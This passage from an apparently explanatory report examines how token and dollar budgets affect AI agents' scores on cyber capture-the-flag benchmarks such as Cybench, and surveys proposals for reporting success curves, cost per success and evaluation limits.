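Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek gained much less from extra spending than they had on Cybench, and the ranking changed. Opus 4.8 came first with an average of about 6 tool calls per question, while DeepSeek came last with 48. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money on a CTF challenge lets an agent explore further and recover from false starts. In an investigation, it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the crucial evidence.

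Unlike the other two models, GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations than on Cybench, though perhaps only because it had more room to improve on them. The contrast between attack and defence is therefore weaker than the other two models' results suggest.

The team also ran DeepSeek again with a cap of $4.20, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The rerun barely tested the effect of extra spending, because DeepSeek's total cost fell from $43.50 to $39.29. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of its 93 runs, up from 8 at the lower cap, and may have kept some of those runs from using the extra money.

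The gains may also be small because the models had memorised some answers. With no tools and only the questions, Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. An agent needs almost no budget to give an answer it already knows, so memorised answers would make a score look less dependent on spending.

### Why heavy users of tokens can still score badly

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, published in April 2026, concludes that models which use more tokens don't reliably do better, which seems at first to contradict the gains on Cybench. Each of its ten agents had up to 60 steps to break into a separate machine. Because the agents captured no final flags in early trials, the researchers gave partial credit for intermediate milestones, such as finding a password or gaining access to an ordinary user's account. One language model summarised the record of each run, and a second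 decided which milestones the agent had reached.

| Model | Tokens, in millions | Average steps per run | Steps toward the flag completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 58.1 | 59.7 | 20% |
| Devstral 2512 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 21% |
| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 46.4 | 55.4 | 13% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 31.9 | 57.0 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 48.9 | 16% |
| Palmyra X5 | 20.6 | 42.7 | 20% |
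| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.8 | 43.6 | 5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 16.6 | 31.0 | 12% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 8.8 | 23.1 | 12% |

The token figures are probably totals for all ten challenges, although the study describes them as averages per challenge. If they were averages, MiMo-V2 Flash would have used almost a million tokens per step, and testing all ten models once would have cost about $1,300 at the listed input prices, while the study reports about $70. The comparison between models is the same either way.

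Across all ten models, success rises somewhat with token use, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This is almost entirely due to the three models that used the fewest tokens and also had the three lowest scores. Among the other seven, the correlation is close to zero. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the highest score by a wide margin, with little more than half the tokens of MiMo-V2 Flash.

These results compare different models, whereas the Cybench replays compare the same model at two budgets. A weak agent often uses many tokens because it is failing, since a run that finds the flag can stop early and one that doesn't may continue to the limit. In Kassianik and colleagues' data, Opus 4.8 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.5 and solved fewer challenges, yet it gained the most from a higher cap. Cutting its cap to $0.80 would have removed a quarter of its successes, even though the totals alone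 might suggest that spending more was useless.

Agents in the partial-credit study made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to get lost, repeat failed commands or start over. A limit well above 60 steps might have added little for them. The study excluded the most expensive models, so its results fit AISI and Irregular's finding that many older models stopped benefiting from longer runs early on.

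## Proposals for reporting success against budget

Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench scores at $0.80 and $2.10 came from the same runs. Scoring the same runs at two budgets requires a record of what each run had spent when it succeeded. Most proposals for better reporting also depend on such records, but they differ on how large the budget should be and what evaluators should publish.

### Success curves and matched budgets

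McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish success curves instead of single scores, and to show where the gains come from, because a curve alone doesn't. Suppose an agent makes five runs at each of ten challenges, and its solve rate rises from 40% to 50% when the budget doubles. The five extra successes could all be on one challenge it had never solved before, or they could be one more success on each of five challenges it already solved some of the time. An official worried about new attack skills would care much more about the first case.

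Once the runs at the highest budget are done, drawing the curve of success against budget adds almost no expense. Because every point on the curve comes from those same runs, a lucky set can raise the whole curve, and a smooth line may look more precise than it is.

For comparisons over time, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing old and new models under the same protocol and over the same wide range of budgets. Suppose an older test stopped at 2.5 million tokens and a newer one at 50 million. The evaluator can cut the newer runs off at 2.5 million, but comparing the models at 50 million requires new runs of the older model, which its developer may have withdrawn. Evaluators can make later comparisons easier by recording the number of tokens each run had used by its first success.

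Older reports often give limits in turns or hours, which are hard to convert to tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the equivalents from their own runs. For example, published tests on TerminalBench allowed up to 3.3 hours, and the team's own agents used about 7.3 million tokens in that time. A faster model would have used more, so they treat such figures only as rough reference points.

### Raising the limits until the score stops rising

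Evaluators who follow Wei and colleagues by increasing attempts and turns until the score levels off need a rule for when to stop. The curve that fits the InterCode-CTF results, exp(−0.54 × k^−0.40) for k attempts, never quite levels off. If it held far beyond the ten attempts tested, each doubling of attempts would add at least one percentage point to the score until the number of attempts passed 500. At $10 a run, 500 attempts would cost $5,000 per challenge.

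The curve probably doesn't hold that far, because it approaches 100% and the agent may be unable to solve some challenges in any number of attempts. Still, an evaluator who claims that a score has levelled off should state how small a gain they treat as no gain, and over what increase in budget.

AISI is working on a related idea, the "minimum informative budget". It plans to find this by checking whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing. If a model could solve 40 challenges with 5 million tokens, 46 with 10 million, and 47 with either 20 million or 40 million, the minimum informative budget would be about 20 million tokens. A failure at that budget would be reasonable evidence that the model can't solve the challenge, whereas a failure at 5 million might only mean that it ran out of tokens.

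The evaluator has to pay for runs at 40 million tokens to learn that 20 million were enough. The savings come later, when it tests similar models on the same challenges. But newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, so a minimum budget set for one generation could be too low for the next. Reach can also stop growing while reliability continues to improve. In that case, an evaluator using 20 million tokens would know which challenges the model can solve, but might still underestimate how often it solves them.

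### Operating points and the cost of a success

Kassianik and colleagues report operating points. Measuring these takes fewer resources than measuring a plateau, but a reader whose budget exceeds the highest one tested learns little from them. The team also found that a model's name is not enough to identify an operating point, since the GPT-5.6 models scored differently after OpenAI verified the team's account. Their paper lists the date of each run.

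Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. It gives two examples from its own challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

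Many criminals could afford $224 or $965, so Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, even though both success rates look low. It accepts that this reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who can't risk being noticed, because a failed run could expose them as well as waste money.

Estimates based on a few successes are very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a success rate of 4.16%. If the second row reflects a single success, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

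For a challenge that no run solved, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. That amount gives a rough lower bound on the expected cost per success. If many independent runs all fail, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 3 divided by the number of runs, and therefore that the expected cost per success is at least a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spent $10,000 on many failed runs could say that a success would probably cost more than $3,300, but giving up after $2 would leave the cost almost unknown.

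METR lists an equivalent measure by Erol and colleagues, who call it cost-of-pass and calculate it separately for each problem. Suppose an agent makes ten $1 runs at each of two challenges in a benchmark, solving the first every time and the second once. A success costs $1 on the first challenge and $10 on the second. The combined cost per success is $20 / 11, or $1.82, which greatly understates the cost for someone who needs to solve the second challenge.

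### Why the cost per success falls and then rises

The cost per success also depends on the cap. If every failed run continues until it reaches the cap,

cost per success = (cost of the successful runs + cap × number of failed runs) / number of successes.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs. Two succeed after spending 50 cents each, 18 after spending between $1 and $5 (an average of $3), and four after spending an average of $12. The other 76 never succeed.

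| Cap | Successes | Cost of successful runs | Cost of failed runs | Total | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $1 | $98 | $99 | $49.50 |
| $5 | 20 | $55 | $400 | $455 | $22.75 |
| $20 | 24 | $103 | $1,520 | $1,623 | $67.63 |

At a cap of $1, the evaluator stops most runs before they can succeed and pays for 98 failures to get two successes, an average of $49.50 per success. Raising the cap to $5 adds $356 to the total cost and 18 successes, at $19.78 each, so the average falls. Raising it again to $20 adds $1,168 but only four successes, at $292 each, so the average rises. By then, most of the money goes to runs that will never succeed.

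AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their own difficult challenges. They suggest setting the cap near the lowest point to learn as much as possible about a model's ability without overspending. But a higher cap can reveal more capability. In the example, the $5 cap misses four of the 24 successes. If those four were the only successes on one challenge, the evaluator would record that challenge as unsolved. The $20 cap is therefore better for finding out what the agent can do, although the $5 cap gives more successes per dollar.

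On Irregular's second challenge, the average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost only $7.15. Failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 iterations. If no successful run cost more than $10, a $10 cap would have kept every success and cut the expected cost per success from $965 to at most about $240.

An evaluator who picks the cost cap after seeing the successes will usually make the agent look cheaper than it would be in new runs. Other runs might succeed only after spending $12 or $15, and a $10 cap would stop them before they did. Testing the chosen cap on new runs would avoid this bias.

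### Counting tokens and dollars

Two evaluators can also publish different budgets for the same run because they count tokens differently. The table compares three counting rules for the earlier example in which each turn adds 1,000 tokens. It leaves out output tokens and uses Anthropic's prices for cached text.

| Counting rule | Run of 10 turns | Run of 100 turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input, cached or not | 55,000 | 5,050,000 | 92-fold |
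| New text only | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10-fold |
| Weighted by price | 17,000 | 620,000 | 36-fold |

*When Agents Slow Down* counts cached tokens in full but argues that this choice hardly matters when the budget axis is logarithmic. The context window limits how much old text each call can contain, so in a very long session the total and the new text grow at about the same rate. Leaving out cached tokens would move the curve sideways without changing its shape. This argument is reasonable for the study's sessions of up to 100 million tokens, but less so for a short CTF run. Before the context window fills, the total grows much faster than the new text, so the counting rule also changes how steep the curve is.

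Reporting costs in dollars also requires choices about which prices to use and which expenses to include. For models available from several providers, Kassianik and colleagues used the average price of three, so a buyer who finds the cheapest provider would pay less. In their defensive tests, they charged half a cent for each web search and $1.29 for each domain's ownership history. They charged the full price for a history even when they had saved a copy from an earlier run, so the cost did not depend on the order of the runs. METR recommends including every cost of the work, such as computing power for experiments. In a CTF test, that could include the processors that run a long password search.

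Dollar curves also go out of date as prices fall, so Irregular suggests that evaluators rerun their tests regularly or publish token counts, which Kapoor and colleagues had already recommended. If all prices fall by half, the old score at $2 becomes the new score at $1. But if the original test stopped at $2, it doesn't show what an agent would score with $2 at the new prices. Token counts should list new input, cached input and output separately, because their prices can change by different amounts.

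### Replays, long runs and forecasts

Replayed caps are a safe substitute for real ones only if agents don't know their budget. Evaluators who follow METR's advice to tell agents their limits therefore need separate runs at each budget.

Those separate runs need not add many tokens. A failed run at each of 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens uses 62.5 million in total, only 25% more than the 50-million-token run alone. However, differences between budgets then partly reflect luck. For example, in Kassianik and colleagues' separate defensive runs, DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.9 to a gain of 6.9. An evaluator could instead use replays for most of the benchmark and check the results with runs under real low caps on a few challenges.

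A curve based on equal caps for each run also doesn't show what an agent would achieve with a budget shared across tasks. METR notes that evaluators can give every task the same budget or divide an average budget according to the difficulty of each task. Ten challenges with caps of 10 million tokens could use up to 100 million in total. If the agent solves eight of them with 1 million tokens each, a company or attacker with a shared budget could spend the remaining 92 million on the last two.

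Continuing only a random sample of failures to the higher cap would reduce the cost of long runs. In the invented example with 100 runs, continuing all 80 failures from $5 to $20 costs $1,168 and finds four more successes. Continuing 20 of them would cost about $292 and find one success on average. Finding one would suggest that some late successes exist, but the sample would be too small to estimate their number well.

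Forecasting the end of a curve from short runs would save much more, but nobody has shown that it works reliably. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods. Suppose an agent solves 20% of challenges at 1.25 million tokens, 25% at 2.5 million and 30% at 5 million. If each further doubling also added five points, it would solve about 47% at 50 million. But if the remaining challenges needed skills that the agent lacks, it might stop at 35%, and nobody could tell this from the short runs. GLM-5.2 stalled after its first 11 steps on The Last Ones, so a forecast from those steps would probably have overestimated its final result.

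AISI could test its forecasting methods on existing runs. It has results up to 50 million tokens for at least ten models, so it could make forecasts from the first 5 million tokens and compare those forecasts with the actual results.

### What a report should state

AISI asks evaluators to disclose their token, turn, cost and time limits. Attempts, submissions, refusals and scaffolds can also change CTF scores, so a reader needs somewhat more:

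- the model, its reasoning setting, the scaffold, the tools and the dates of the runs
- every cap on a run, and whether the agent knew about it
- what the agent could see of its own history, and when compaction began
- how many attempts and submissions it had, what feedback it got, and how the attempts were combined into a score
- how the evaluator counted tokens, and which prices it used
- the solve rate at several budgets, with its uncertainty
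- the total cost, the number of successes and the reasons for the failures

An entry for Cybench could look like this, with invented details and results:

Model X attempted each of Cybench's 40 challenges five times between 1 and 3 October 2026. It used its high reasoning setting and a ReAct scaffold with command-line and Python tools but no internet access. Each run was capped at 10 million tokens, counting all input, cached text, output and reasoning. Each command was limited to 180 seconds, but there was no cap on turns, dollars or total time. The context was compacted when it reached 90% of the window. The agent could submit three flags per run and was told whether each was correct, but it did not know its token budget. Tokens cost an average of $0.20 per million, including cached text. Scores are averages over all 200 runs, and scores for lower caps come from replaying those runs.

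| Token cap | Successful runs | Solve rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 80 | 40% | $32.00 | $0.40 |
| 2.5 million | 100 | 50% | $65.00 | $0.65 |
| 5 million | 114 | 57% | $111.50 | $0.98 |
| 10 million | 124 | 62% | $192.50 | $1.55 |

The 95% interval for the solve rate at the highest cap is 50% to 74%. The agent solved 30 challenges at least once and 27 at least twice. All 76 failed runs reached the token cap, with no refusals or technical errors.

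This entry shows that the solve rate rose by five points over the last doubling of the budget, so 62% is probably not the agent's limit. A buyer can also calculate that the last ten successes cost $81, or $8.10 each, about five times the average. The entry is only slightly longer than an ordinary benchmark description, and everything in it comes from one set of runs.

### Who reports success against budget now

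AISI has gone furthest in reporting success against budget. It tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports which tasks they can solve at each budget and how reliably. In March 2026, it noted that some other organisations had begun to report the limits they set, but not consistently.

System cards have usually given success rates with little or no information about cost. Irregular names two exceptions, both for models from 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost per attempt on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, for all attempts and for successful ones. Dividing the average for all attempts by the success rate gives the cost per success. An update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 directly reports the cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

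The evidence for 2026 is less clear. AISI wrote in July that leading AI providers were supporting better reporting of this kind, but did not name them. According to METR, OpenAI published a curve in May that shows how the chance of solving one mathematics problem changes with computing power. METR also describes results in the Claude Opus 5 system card that compare the model with what a person achieved in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Those times help readers judge how hard the tasks are, but are not a substitute for reporting the model's own budget.

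Some public leaderboards now show costs by default. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both measures. Princeton University's *About HAL* illustrates the reason with a hypothetical agent that is 1% more accurate but ten times as expensive. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* has a similar chart.

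A Pareto frontier compares agents, usually at one setting each, while a success curve shows how one agent improves as its budget grows. If an agent costs $1 on average and scores 50%, the frontier doesn't show what it would score with a $2 cap.

Princeton University's leaderboard, *HAL*, is also of limited use for current CTF results. Its nine benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service, but not hacking. *HAL* reports 26,597 runs and says the team has paused adding new models. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on one benchmark with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the one the team had used, so a model's ranking depends partly on its scaffold.

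Official guidance is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST announced a voluntary draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers language models and agents and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments until the end of March.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US. The guidance advises evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost when choosing how many test items and trials to run. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice.

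The network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, although it says many of its recommendations apply to them. It refers readers to the NIST draft and to a protocol from METR for matters such as scaffold design. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Nobody can reproduce a capped CTF score without knowing the cap, so meeting that requirement would mean disclosing at least the limits, if not the whole success curve.
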